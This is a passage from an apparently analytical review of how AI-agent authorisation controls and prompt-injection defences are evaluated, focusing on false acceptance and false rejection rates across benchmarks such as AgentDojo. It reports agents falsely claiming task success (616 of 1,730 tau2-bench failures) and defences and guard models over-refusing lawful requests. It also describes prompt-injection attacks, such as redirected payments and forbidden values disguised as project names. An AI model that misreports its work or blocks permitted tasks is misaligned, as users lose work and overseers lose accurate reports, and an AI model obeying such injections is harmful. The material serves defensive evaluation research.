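The zero in the last column was likely because PAuth denies any call that doesn't match a rule exactly. Each attack differs from the task by construction, so a correct set of rules must reject it. PAuth would also get a perfect result on attacks if the language model failed to produce usable code, because it would then permit no calls. The 634 attacks do check that the enforcement works and that none of the derived rules was too loose, but they are a much weaker test of whether the control interprets people's requests correctly.

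The benign tasks are more informative on that point, but their result depends on how the requests are worded. For the results above, Sharma and colleagues rewrote tasks whose instructions were partly in files, so that every request was complete in itself. They acknowledge that the benchmark suits language models, since its tasks have little ambiguity and every necessary tool is available. In a later revision of the paper, PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without asking the user when they had the refined wording, but only 71 when they had the original wording. For the other 29, the user had to supply something the request left open.

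The 634 attacks also amount to fewer than 634 independent tests, because the rules for every attack on a given task derive from the same piece of generated code. If that code is right, the attacks on that task will probably all fail, and if it is too loose, several may succeed together. The attacks are unevenly spread across tasks. The five shopping tasks account for 104 of them, and travel and shopping together account for 48% of the attacks but a quarter of the tasks.

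"Blocked" also has a special meaning here. Hagverdiyev points out that all 634 attacks triggered a permission dialog instead of an outright denial, so they count as "ask" verdicts that await the user's answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that a question about one particular payment is easier and safer to answer than a request for general permission to transfer money. That seems right, but a user who expects a payment to Citi could easily miss that the amount is a dollar too high.

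### Attacks that need no extra tool

An attack that makes the agent use an unrelated tool is easier to recognise than one that changes the recipient of a payment the user requested. Li and colleagues separated these cases in AgentDojo by comparing the tool calls needed for each user task with those needed for the attack. In 524 of the 629 task-attack pairs, the attack needs at least one tool that the task does not. In 85, it uses only the task's own tools, with a changed argument such as a recipient or file path. Li and colleagues left the other 20 pairs out of the main results because they have no comparable malicious call. Most of these are attacks meant to stop the agent from working.

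Their own control, ToolFence, makes a plan before the agent reads any outside content. The plan lists the permitted tools and also where each sensitive argument must come from, so that a payment's recipient might have to appear in the bill that the user named. They compared it with several existing defences. Tool Filter asks a model which tools the task needs and hides the rest. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and tracks where every value in it came from. The ASRs, averaged over six styles of injected instruction, were:

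| Model | Defence | All 609 attacks | 524 with an extra tool | 85 with the task's own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 21.20% | 20.08% | 28.11% |
| | Tool Filter | 1.67% | 0.45% | 9.18% |
| | CaMeL | 0.42% | 0.20% | 1.80% |
| | ToolFence | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.80% |
| GPT-4o | None | 38.01% | 36.80% | 45.50% |
| | Tool Filter | 6.76% | 4.90% | 18.20% |
| | CaMeL | 1.28% | 1.00% | 3.00% |
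| | ToolFence | 0.90% | 0.70% | 2.10% |

With Qwen3-max, Tool Filter's pooled ASR is only 1.67%, partly because attacks that need an extra tool make up 86% of the set. The attacks that use the task's own tools are the other 14%, but they account for about three quarters of Tool Filter's failures. A control that stopped every attack of the first kind and let every attack of the second kind succeed would have a pooled ASR of only 14%.

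The pooled rate also depends on the kind of work. Attacks that use the task's own tools make up 29% of the banking pairs but 7.5% of the workspace pairs. If Tool Filter's rates with Qwen3-max for these attacks and for the other attacks were the same in both suites, its pooled ASR would be about 3.0% for banking and 1.1% for workspace. A bank would therefore do better to look at the two rates separately and weight them for its own agents.

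These are still ASRs, so part of the gap comes from the model. Even with no defence, attacks that use the task's own tools succeeded more often against Qwen3-max. Dividing each rate by the undefended rate roughly corrects for this. Tool Filter's rate is 33% of the undefended rate for attacks with the task's own tools and only 2% for attacks with an extra tool, so its weakness against the first kind is real. ToolFence's rates are too low to support fine comparisons, because 0.80% of 85 attacks is less than one attack per style. Execution errors also count as failed attacks, so a defence that makes the agent crash can look better than it is.

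The exact figures also deserve some caution because they differ between versions of the paper. Another version, which tests the same model, Qwen3-max, on AgentDojo, reports an ASR of 0.0% rather than 0.20% for ToolFence, and 0.8% rather than 7.09% for PromptArmor, a defence that removes suspicious text. Both versions report that Tool Filter is weaker when the attack uses the task's own tools.

### How the mix of attacks changes the FAR

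Li and colleagues also measured the false acceptance rate directly. They collected proposed actions from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentDojo's banking suite and 40 ASB cases. They then added matched legitimate actions and two kinds of constructed violation, using a permission at the wrong stage of a task and reusing a permission that had run out. The final set had 285 unauthorised proposals, 227 legitimate ones and 39 model errors. They excluded the model errors from both the false acceptance rate and the rate of legitimate acceptances.

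A version of the control that checked only the tool allowed 254 of the 285 unauthorised proposals, a FAR of 89%. Adding a check on where the arguments came from stopped 23 of these, checking the stage of the task stopped another 113, and checking the number of uses stopped a further 113. With all four checks, the control allowed 5 unauthorised proposals, a FAR of 1.8%.

The 89% is high largely because of the constructed violations. The 226 proposals stopped by the last two checks appear to be these violations, and a control that looks only at the tool cannot detect them. Without them, the same control would have allowed 28 of 59 proposals, or 47%. A different tester might have constructed fewer violations, or added some that ToolFence itself could not detect. A single FAR does not show these choices, so the report should give the number of attempts and misses for each kind of violation.

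All five remaining misses come from one banking task, in which the user's request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. A check on where the value came from accepts the account because it appears in the user's request. Arguably, the user did authorise a payment to that account, in which case the label needs correcting before anyone changes the control.

Results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. The version of the paper that reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo also reports that ToolFence with Qwen3-max has an ASR of 4.2% on the mixed ASB set and 29.4% on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread over long tasks. Any fixed set of attacks also understates what an attacker can achieve by adapting to the control.

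## Measuring false rejection

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, report that studies of agent authorisation almost always leave out the false denial rate (FRR). They argue that a credible evaluation must report it alongside the attack results for the same realistic workflows. In one test they propose, an agent writes a research report to its permitted folder and then tries to write another file elsewhere. The tester checks that the control allows the first write and blocks the second.

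### What attack-only tests miss

A faulty control can score well on attacks if its faults make it block requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different study from Jing's work on Windows agents, had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, review 80 forbidden and 80 lawful requests. The software blocked a request whenever it could not parse the model's answer. When the model had to set out its findings in a structured form, none of the forbidden requests ran, but 58 of those 80 blocks came from unusable answers, and only 10 of the 80 lawful requests went through. When every answer was forced into a valid format, 71 lawful requests went through and still no forbidden ones did, so a test using only forbidden requests would have scored the two versions the same.

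The same study tested having a second reviewer check everything the first one allowed. The first reviewer, Qwen3.5-27B, had wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests. The second, OpenAI's guard model Safeguard, caught that error but also vetoed 171 of 767 lawful requests. A tester who looked only at the forbidden requests would have recorded a small improvement and missed the false rejections.

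Some defences reject harmless requests because of their surface features. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to reject injected instructions, as well as separate filters. Inserting a single word or word fragment that is common in attacks raised refusal rates for harmless requests by 40–50%. The fine-tuned models also refused the second of two harmless tasks in one prompt in up to 90% of cases, although they handled the same task correctly by itself. Both behaviours would improve a defence's score on an attack benchmark.

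The missing false rejection rate cannot be calculated afterwards from attack data either. The payment policy in *APort Vault* allowed 99.27% of 25,640 transfer calls at three of the benchmark's levels. The paper does not treat this as a measure of usability, because all the calls came from attacks.

### Building the benign set

Ordinary tasks should make up much of the benign set because they make up most of an agent's work. The 50 legitimate actions in *Parallax* are ordinary tasks such as file edits, software builds, emails and requests to approved sites. Its strictest setting blocked 18 of them, 14 because one classifier labelled actions such as writing a file or sending an email as injection attacks with full confidence. The classifier's training data included the text of attacks but no ordinary agent actions. A few dozen everyday tasks are enough to expose a fault that large, but they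 are a weak test for smaller ones. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that its policy blocked none of 14 legitimate actions, but warns that results on such selected examples do not estimate a rate for a wider population.

Rare but valid tasks test the parts of a policy that its authors thought about least. An evaluator can find them by going through the policy and writing a task for each exception and each less obvious route to a permission. The benchmark by Jing and colleagues has many such cases, because part of it reuses public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that compute whether a written policy permits a request. In one example, Diana may view an expense because she submitted it, and the policy makes submitters editors and editors viewers. Safeguard missed this chain and denied her access. It denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests in this part of the benchmark, an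 FRR of 22.7%. In the other part, it judged all 160 requests correctly, so its FRR there was 0%.

Timing and repetition also produce rare valid cases. Surapani and colleagues suggest a case in which a user grants an agent an hour of database queries, then revokes the permission after 45 minutes. The control has to allow the earlier queries and stop the later ones. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a rule meant to catch agents stuck in a loop limits identical calls to three. The rule raised a false alarm on an agent that had good reason to reread a list of labels while adding labels.

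Borderline tasks resemble attacks but are legitimate. For the folder assistant, one might be a request to summarise a report that quotes a phishing email, or to send the summary to the company's outside auditor when the policy allows it. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that such tasks are needed because a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts. The paper refers to NotInject, a dataset of harmless inputs that contain words typical of attacks. But inserting trigger words produces only one kind of borderline case. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject's creators thought their dataset might understate overblocking on realistic prompts, and uses security-related prompts from public collections instead. A benign set should probably contain both kinds of prompt.

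### Ordinary and borderline users in Gandalf

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much false rejection rates can differ between ordinary and borderline requests. Its attacks came from players of an online game who try to make a chatbot reveal a password, so it needed two sets of benign requests from elsewhere. One set had 1,000 general prompts from a public chat dataset. The other had 60 prompts that the researchers wrote to trigger false rejections, such as a request to convert the word "BINGO" to base64, a common text encoding.

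The models are long out of date, and the defences protected a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions. The false positive rates are still instructive:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | GPT-4o-mini, borderline | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the secret | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and keyword check | 2.4% | 23.7% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
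| Short instruction and second model as checker | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction and both checks | 2.2% | 32.2% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The keyword check blocks any message that contains "password" or "secret", so it stops a user who asks for advice on protecting a password. With GPT-4, this check probably accounts for most of the combined defence's false positives. The long instruction with GPT-4o-mini is more worrying, because its rate is 0.1% on ordinary prompts but 11.9% on borderline ones, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would miss the problem.

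As with the mix of attacks, the overall rate depends on the mix of requests, so it is best to report the rates for borderline and other requests separately. If one request in ten were borderline, the combined defence with GPT-4 would have an FRR of about 4.3%. If half were borderline, the FRR would be about 14%. Pfister and colleagues give an IT support bot as an example of a system that would receive more borderline messages.

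Before counting, the researchers excluded every prompt that the model refused with no defence in place, because they attributed those refusals to the model's own safety training rather than to the defence. The published percentages imply that about 50 of the 60 borderline prompts remained for GPT-3.5, 59 for GPT-4o-mini and 57 for GPT-4, so the models were not compared on quite the same prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that remained for all of them. The researchers also identified refusals crudely, by looking for stock phrases such as an opening "I'm sorry", which a helpful answer can also contain.

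The equivalent for an agent is to run each benign task with the control off. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test suite whose simulated environment lacked files and emails that the benign tasks needed. The suite counted the resulting "file not found" errors as false rejections. A high false rejection rate for the agent with no defence revealed the mistake, because that agent had nothing that could reject a request.

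### Who decides that an action was legitimate

For each benign case, somebody has to decide in advance that the policy authorises the action. For the 200 requests that Jing and colleagues wrote themselves, three people with security experience independently labelled every request, using the same policy and evidence that the models received. They all agreed on 186. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. Discussing the other 14 changed the majority's label in 3 cases. The researchers then wrote the labels as formal rules, which reproduced 198 of them and left 2 unresolved because of a question about who had issued an approval. For the OpenFGA and Cedar requests, the policy engines supplied the labels. This avoids disagreement, but it works only when the policy is in a form that a computer can evaluate.

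Wrong labels can account for much of a low FRR. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, three annotators checked whether the steps listed for each of 600 tasks were sufficient and stayed within the user's request. Raw agreement was 98.4%, yet at least two annotators marked 20 tasks (3.3%) as failing this check. That percentage is higher than several of the false positive rates in the Gandalf table. A control that blocked only the mislabelled tasks could appear to have an FRR of 3% without having made a mistake.

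When a control blocks a task that looks legitimate, the reviewer also has to find the cause. The policy itself may be wrong or unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 17 gaps in the written policies of two simulated customer-service settings. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades for every booking. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, so both allowing and blocking the change are defensible. A later version of the benchmark set opposite expected answers for two tasks that depend on this point.

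Cao calls such a gap a loophole and distinguishes it from an annotation conflict, in which the expected answer contradicts the policy under any reading. Fixing a conflict means changing the label, while fixing a loophole means clarifying the policy or accepting more than one answer. Cao's advice to audit the policy before labelling anything is sound, though the evidence comes from one benchmark and depends on judgements about which readings are reasonable. A clear policy can also be wrong for a particular case. One rule in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* requires the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company. The rule raised an alarm when the user had already named both the file and the recipient.

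A control may also misapply a correct policy. This was the most common cause in the insurance study, where 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms involved a recipient whom the user had authorised in ordinary prose, which the checker's list of permitted recipients did not take into account. *AGATE* (2026), which tests a control that tracks where data came from, reports eight denials across 11 file-processing scenarios. It traces two of these to the control confusing files with the same name, which is clearly the control's error. Five came from legitimate reuse of content, and one was a transfer that correctly matched a configured rule. If that transfer should have gone ahead, the rule needs changing. The mismatch between the policy gate and the sandbox in Jing's Windows study is a related fault.

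The third possibility is that the request was too vague to authorise anything in particular. In another run from the insurance study, the agent posted to the `/hobbies` page of a website the user had named. The post was authorised only if the user meant the whole site. The sensible verdict is to ask the user, as it was for the 29 underspecified requests in the test of PAuth.

Only the second fault counts towards the FRR as defined earlier, because only in that case did the control block an action that the policy authorised. Blocks caused by a bad policy should still be counted, because the user loses the same work, but they should be counted separately because repairing the control won't help. If a legitimate request is blocked because the reviewing model returned an unusable answer, that is also a false rejection, but it should be listed separately because the remedy is a better output format.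 Blocks triggered by hallucinated actions also need separate treatment.

### Scoring a prohibited and a required use together

Even with sound labels, the average FAR and FRR do not show whether a control can tell a permitted action from a similar forbidden one. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in teams of agents that exchange information. It pairs a prohibited use of protected data with a use that the task requires. A pair can be two runs of the same scenario, with the same data but opposite permissions, or a single run with two values of the same kind, only one of which the agents may send.

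For each pair, D is 1 if the prohibited use takes place and 0 if it doesn't, while A is 1 if the required use is completed and 0 if it isn't. The score, called selective correctness, is

$$C = (1 - D)A$$

so C is 1 only when the control gets both halves right. The order of calculation matters, because the researchers compute C for each pair and then average it. In this invented example, two controls each judge 100 pairs:

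| Result for the pair | Control P | Control Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves right | 80 | 60 |
| Both uses allowed | 0 | 20 |
| Both uses blocked | 0 | 20 |
| Prohibited use allowed, required use blocked | 20 | 0 |
| **FAR** | 20% | 20% |
| **FRR** | 20% | 20% |
| **Average C** | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the averages would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both controls and hide the difference. In general, average C cannot be lower than 1 − FAR − FRR, which is Youden's J, or higher than the smaller of 1 − FAR and 1 − FRR. Here Q is at the bottom of that range and P is at the top. Q treats both halves alike in 40 scenarios, which suggests that the permission doesn't affect its decisions there. P makes just as many mistakes, but they are all in 20 scenarios where it gets both halves wrong. C is therefore useful alongside the two rates, though it doesn't prove that P is safer.

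The main experiment used 32 scenarios, each with one value that the agents had to withhold and another of the same kind that they had to supply. One model drafted a message while a second model, acting as the attacker, tried to get the forbidden value into it. The attacker disguised the value either as a project name or as a report reference, and could adapt its attack over as many as 24 rounds. With three drafting models, three attacking models and two repetitions, this gave 576 runs for each type of attack and each form of review. The results at 24 rounds were:

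| Form of review | Forbidden value withheld: project name / reference | Average C: project name / reference |
|---|---|---|
| By content class | 88.5% / 87.8% | 0 / 0 |
| Object binding | 97.2% / 97.9% | 0.965 / 0.970 |
| Object binding and enforcement | 100% / 100% | 0.995 / 0.997 |

Review by content class looks for sensitive kinds of data, so it would treat the required and forbidden values alike if both were, for example, access codes. It withheld the forbidden value in about 88% of runs, but in none of those runs did it also let the required value through. With object binding, the reviewer receives both values and the permission for each. Enforcement adds a program that deletes the forbidden value from the draft before anything is sent, so success no longer depends on the reviewing model acting on what it found.

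Review by class was almost certain to score zero because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a deterministic check must return the same decision whenever it receives the same information. It therefore cannot block one value and allow another if it receives identical information about both. The experiment was designed to create that situation, so it does not show how often it arises in practice. The results do show how much a control's measured performance depends on the choice of benign cases. In a separate comparison with only one protected value per scenario, review by class leaked nothing in 288 runs and completed 99.65% of the authorised uses. When scenarios included a second value of the same kind with the opposite permission, review by class had no joint successes in 288 runs, while object binding had 282.

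The figures for binding and enforcement depend on someone having registered the values and their permissions beforehand, which is easier in a constructed scenario than in an office. A value counted as "withheld" if it did not appear verbatim in the output, so a reworded or encoded version could have gone undetected.

Pairing also works with fixed actions. In another experiment, several agents each held a fragment of a protected record, and a final agent proposed sending the whole record. A control that inspected the fragments one at a time let through 413 of 480 prohibited uses, while one that inspected them together let through none. Under each control, 459 of 480 authorised uses were completed. The proposals were the same each time, so the improvement on prohibited uses did not increase false rejections here.

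Live results are harder to interpret because a higher usefulness score under attack can mean fewer side effects, with no more of the user's work done. In 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, the control reduced the number of runs that included the attacker's action from 21 to 0, and the number that passed the benchmark's usefulness check rose from 9 to 21. However, the agent made the exact legitimate call that the task required in only 5 runs, with or without the control. In a calendar task, the agent created the right lunch appointment with and without the control, but without it the agent also forwarded a private email, so it failed the usefulness check.

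A can also be 0 when the control has rejected nothing. In one test, a language model had to reassemble a record from its pieces before sending it, and it completed only 14 of 40 authorised uses (35%). When an ordinary program assembled the same pieces, all 40 uses succeeded under the same final check. The model's 26 failures lowered C, but the control did not cause them, so they should not count towards its FRR.

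## How hallucinated actions come to be counted as false rejections

Some model errors make a legitimate task fail without reaching the control, such as when the agent stops early. Others reach the control, which correctly blocks them. The log then contains a harmless request, a block and an unfinished task, just as it would after a genuine false rejection.

### From an invented file name to a recorded false rejection

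Suppose the folder assistant reads two files in `Q3-reports`, then tries to read `Finance/forecast.docx`, a nonexistent file in a folder that nobody mentioned. The control correctly blocks the call, the agent gives up, and the manager gets no email. A tester who labels cases by the user's request alone counts this one toward the false rejection rate (FRR).

That entry could lead a developer to make the wrong fix. Adding `Finance` to the permitted folders would remove the "false rejection", but it would also give the agent access to files it has no reason to open, and the model would still ask for a file that isn't there.

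Whether a hallucination enters the FRR is partly luck. If the model had invented `Q3-reports/forecast.docx` instead, the control would have allowed the call and the file system would have returned "file not found". The agent might have given up in the same way, but there would have been no block to record. A stricter control that permits only files on a fixed list would have blocked this name too. Labelling by request therefore counts more of the model's errors against strict controls than against loose ones.

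A correct block can still make a task fail. With the control off, the request for `Finance/forecast.docx` would also have failed, but the agent might then have written the summary from the two files it had. If the control ends the run at the first violation, the agent can't recover this way.

### Six model errors and their traces

Inventing file names is one of at least six kinds of error the folder assistant could make on a legitimate task, and not all of them inflate the FRR.

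| Model error | Example | Trace in the log | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented argument | Requests a file that does not exist, or emails a made-up person | A well-formed call with a value that appears in neither the request nor any earlier tool result | A correct block looks like a false rejection |
| Wrong tool | Runs a disk check instead of reading a file | A call with no connection to the task, or a tool name missing from the tool list | A correct block looks like a false rejection |
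| Repeated call | Lists the folder over and over | Identical calls with identical results | A rule against loops may block it, but some repeats are legitimate |
| Unparsable output | Writes a call with a bracket missing | A parser error and no proposed action | The task fails without a verdict, or the software records a block |
| Early stop | Reads two files and ends the run | No email call and no final status | The task fails without a block |
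| False claim of success | Reports that it sent the email when it did not | A claim of completion with no matching change in the mailbox | The failure disappears, along with any false rejection behind it |

A program can find some of these errors by comparing each call with the list of available tools and the arguments they accept. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, did this for ten models, using 60 prompts per model designed to provoke them. Each model received the prompts twice, once through an interface that enforced the tool definitions and once through an interface that let it write the call as free text for a program to parse. The published rates work out at 94 faulty calls in 600 attempts (16%) with enforced definitions and 228 in 600 (38%) with free text. Calls to tools that don't exist rose from 3 to 34.

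The prompts were adversarial, so these percentages don't show how often faulty calls occur in ordinary work. Low rates can also reflect refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 made no faulty calls with the enforced definitions, but it made no call on 70% of those prompts. The difference between the interfaces still matters to a tester because switching interfaces could change the number of blocked benign tasks even if the control stays the same.

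In 21 of the faulty calls, the model wrote a number as text, so an amount appeared as `"100"` where the tool expected `100`. A strict checker rejects such a call, while a lenient one converts the text to a number. If the policy authorises a payment of 100, rejecting the call is arguably a false rejection despite the model's formatting error, because the action is unambiguous.

A check against tool definitions misses errors of meaning. `Finance/forecast.docx` is a valid value for a file path, and a call to an irrelevant tool also passes if its arguments are correct. In a scripted test by Iyer, 61 of 400 calls that used one tool's arguments with another tool passed because the two tools accepted the same fields.

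This limitation helps explain the very low rate in *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models add parameters that a tool's documentation does not list. Across 16 models and 6 tools, this happened in 0.78% of 768 test instances, or about six times. A stricter system prompt reduced the rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but if the instances were evenly divided between the two prompts, the difference is only one or two cases. The rate excludes invented values for documented parameters, so it doesn't show that invented file names or recipients are rare. *HALLPERM* also reports unsafe intent in the models' written reasoning in 65.95% of instances. Stated intent is not a proposed action, so it belongs in neither the FRR nor the false acceptance rate (FAR).

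Agents also often make errors that never lead to a block. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. None of the runs tested a security control, and 1,730 (more than one in six) failed. A tester who counted every unfinished benign task as a false rejection would attribute all such failures to the control.

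In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have finished the task. These false successes made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the claims by matching phrases in the agent's last message, a method that agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures.

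On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, older models claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures in which they reported a status. Advani excluded another 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting a status. Repeated calls appeared here too, and runs in which the agent admitted failure typically included two or three attempts in a row to place the same order.

False claims of success can lower a measured FRR. If the control wrongly blocks the email but the agent tells the user it was sent, a tester who relies on the final message will record a success, so it is safer to check the mailbox. Asking a language model to read the transcript is unlikely to help. Across five judge models and five prompts, the best score for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

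### How AgentGuardian counted hallucinations

When Li and colleagues tested ToolFence, they excluded 39 model errors from their rates. Abaev and colleagues instead reported such errors as a separate rate, the benign execution failure rate (BEFR). Their control, AgentGuardian, learns its rules during a staging phase, when it records the agent performing legitimate tasks and builds a graph of the tool sequences that occur. It then groups similar tool inputs and derives a text pattern for each group, along with limits on input length, time of day and processing time. Once the control is active, every call must follow a path in the graph, match a pattern and stay within the limits. A violation raises an alert and interrupts the agent.

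The researchers tested it on two applications, both running GPT-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic using the web and local files, then emails a summary. IT Support diagnoses complaints about a simulated computer. For each application, they generated 100 benign inputs, using 60 to learn the rules and 40 for the test. They added 10 misleading inputs, which contained incorrect values or prompts meant to divert the agent from its task.

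All three rates count whole samples, not individual tool calls. The FAR is a share of the misleading inputs, and the FRR a share of the benign samples. The BEFR is the number of failed benign samples divided by all benign samples, and the accompanying text restricts it to failures caused by hallucination.

| Application | FAR | FRR | BEFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
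| IT Support | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| **Both** | **2 of 20 (10%)** | **8 of 80 (10%)** | **6 of 80 (7.5%)** |

These samples are small, so the rates have wide margins of error. The model invented names of files to summarise in the four Knowledge Assistant failures and proposed irrelevant tools in the two IT Support failures. AgentGuardian flagged all six as violations. The researchers then reran the six samples and concluded that the inputs were harmless and that hallucination, not a fault in the learned rules, had caused the failures.

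A further test replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The number of benign samples that went wrong rose to 24 for the Knowledge Assistant and 13 for IT Support. The paper does not give the totals, but if each application again had 40 benign test samples, the combined rate rose from 7.5% to 46%. An increase is plausible, because *HalluWorld* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, used GPT-4o-mini for its terminal tasks on the grounds that the model's errors are more varied than those of stronger models.

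Some of the increase may come from worse rules rather than from mistakes during the test. Abaev and colleagues report that with smaller models, planning errors also entered the traces from which AgentGuardian learned its rules, and made those rules worse. If they relearned the rules for GPT-4o-mini, the control changed as well as the model.

### The same 14 blocks, three false rejection rates

AgentGuardian stopped 14 of the 80 benign samples. The FRR depends on how many of those the tester attributes to the model.

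| Treatment of the 14 blocked samples | FRR | Attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| All count as false rejections | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | none |
| As published | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Four disputed samples also move to the model | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

The four disputed samples had inputs up to five times longer than expected or took up to ten times longer to process. Abaev and colleagues counted them as false rejections but suggest they could arguably fall under the BEFR. This suggestion is unconvincing because a long document or a slow server is not a hallucination, and the limits came from only 60 examples of normal work. The paper's definition of false rejection also includes benign samples that exceed a learned limit by more than a factor of two.

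The other four false rejections came from legitimate tool sequences that had not occurred during staging. The control treats an unfamiliar but sensible sequence the same as an irrelevant tool call because neither is in the graph. Only someone who understands the task can tell them apart. Classifying the two IT Support cases as hallucinations therefore takes more judgement than classifying the four invented file names, which anyone can check against the folder's contents.

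A model that hallucinates more can make the same control look more accurate, because the published FRR divides by all 80 benign samples, including six that could not count as false rejections because the model had hallucinated. Among the other 74, the control wrongly stopped 8, or 10.8%. If GPT-4o-mini had hallucinated in 37 of the 80 and the control had still wrongly stopped 10.8% of the rest, there would have been about 4.6 false rejections, and the FRR over all 80 samples would have fallen from 10% to 5.8%.

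### Weak points in the attribution

The printed formula for the BEFR does not match its description. It divides "failed benign samples" by benign samples without specifying the cause of failure. Read literally, it would also count any false rejection that ended a task. If all eight false rejections did so, the BEFR would be 14 of 80 instead of 6 of 80. The formula would also count a task that failed because the mail server was down. Anyone who reuses the metric should specify the cause of failure in the numerator.

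A second weakness is that the researchers did not run the same tasks with AgentGuardian off. They describe the BEFR as measuring failures caused by the model rather than by enforcement, but without that comparison they cannot show that the six tasks would have failed anyway. An agent that receives "file not found" may list the folder again and find the right name. If AgentGuardian stopped the agent before it could do so, both the hallucination and the control contributed to the failure.

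The reruns are weaker evidence than they seem. A sample that succeeds on the second attempt probably had a harmless input, but an intermittent fault in the control would produce the same result. Such a fault is plausible in AgentGuardian because some of its rules depend on timing. One example rule allows file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25 and limits processing to about 9.8 seconds. An identical call could fail in the evening and pass the next morning, or fail when the model's server is slow. Resubmitting the original call to the control under the original conditions would be a more direct test.

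They also reran only the samples they had attributed to hallucination. Some of the four unfamiliar tool sequences might have disappeared on a second run, which would suggest that the model had strayed from the task. Rerunning all 14 blocked samples would have tested both explanations in the same way.

The BEFR may also miss hallucinations that the control let through. AgentGuardian's patterns check the form of a file name, not whether the file exists. The last alternative in the same example rule accepts any path that starts with `./`, ends in `.txt` and contains no spaces, so the model could invent a name of that form and the control would allow it. The paper reports only hallucinations that the control flagged, so it is unclear whether anyone looked for others.

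The FAR has its own problem, since some of the "malicious" inputs are merely malformed. The two printed examples for the Knowledge Assistant use the email addresses `gracewilson@@mail` and `isabellahughes.mailc`, neither of which could receive a message. One example also asks for files from `C:\Program Files`, which is closer to a real violation. A competent attacker would supply a working address, and the learned pattern might well accept a Gmail account because the benign examples include one at `gmail.com`. The IT Support examples are more realistic because they include requests to run system commands, and this was the application in which AgentGuardian missed two malicious inputs.

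### What fingerprint testing does with failed scans

Biometric testers had to deal with a similar problem long before AI agents. A fingerprint reader can turn away an employee because it fails to match a good scan or because it never gets a usable scan, perhaps because of an injured finger. Testers call the second problem a failure to acquire. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for these tests, excludes failures to acquire from the false non-match rate (FNMR), which measures the matching software. It includes them in the FRR, which measures the whole system. For a single attempt, with FTA as the failure-to-acquire rate,

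$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + (1 - \text{FTA}) \times \text{FNMR}$$

Applied to AgentGuardian, the BEFR takes the place of FTA, and the share of the remaining samples that the control wrongly stopped takes the place of FNMR:

$$0.075 + 0.925 \times \frac{8}{74} = 0.175$$

The formula must also give 17.5%, because it covers the same 14 samples out of 80. But it separately reports the model's failures, the control's errors on the 74 samples where the model didn't fail, and the total that a user would experience. It divides the control's errors by 74 rather than 80 so that a worse model can't make the control look better.

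The standard calculates the false acceptance rate (FAR) for a single attempt by multiplying the false match rate by (1 − FTA), where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate. A scanner that often fails to read fingers therefore lowers the system's FAR, because it often fails to read impostors' fingers too. Similarly, an agent that makes many mistakes can have a low attack success rate because it fails to carry out the attacks correctly.

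The analogy is closest for unparsable output and early stops, where the control has no action to judge. With an invented file name, the control receives an action and judges it, so this is more like a quality check rejecting a bad scan. The formula also assumes a single attempt. For systems that allow several, ISO/IEC requires testers to measure error rates directly on complete transactions, because repeated attempts by the same person are not independent. Error rates for an agent that can revise a blocked call also need to be measured on complete transactions.

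Separating the causes can let vendors manipulate their results in biometrics too. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, point out that stricter quality control can reduce matching errors while increasing failures to acquire. A vendor who published only the matching errors could reduce them by rejecting more scans as unusable. Including both matching errors and failures to acquire in the FRR removes that advantage. Under the guide and the later standard, testers may also exclude data only for causes they have fixed in advance, independently of the matching scores. By contrast, Abaev and colleagues introduced the BEFR after noticing hallucinations during their evaluation. That is a natural way to discover a category, but the first use of the BEFR should count as exploratory.

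### Whether to separate the two kinds of failure

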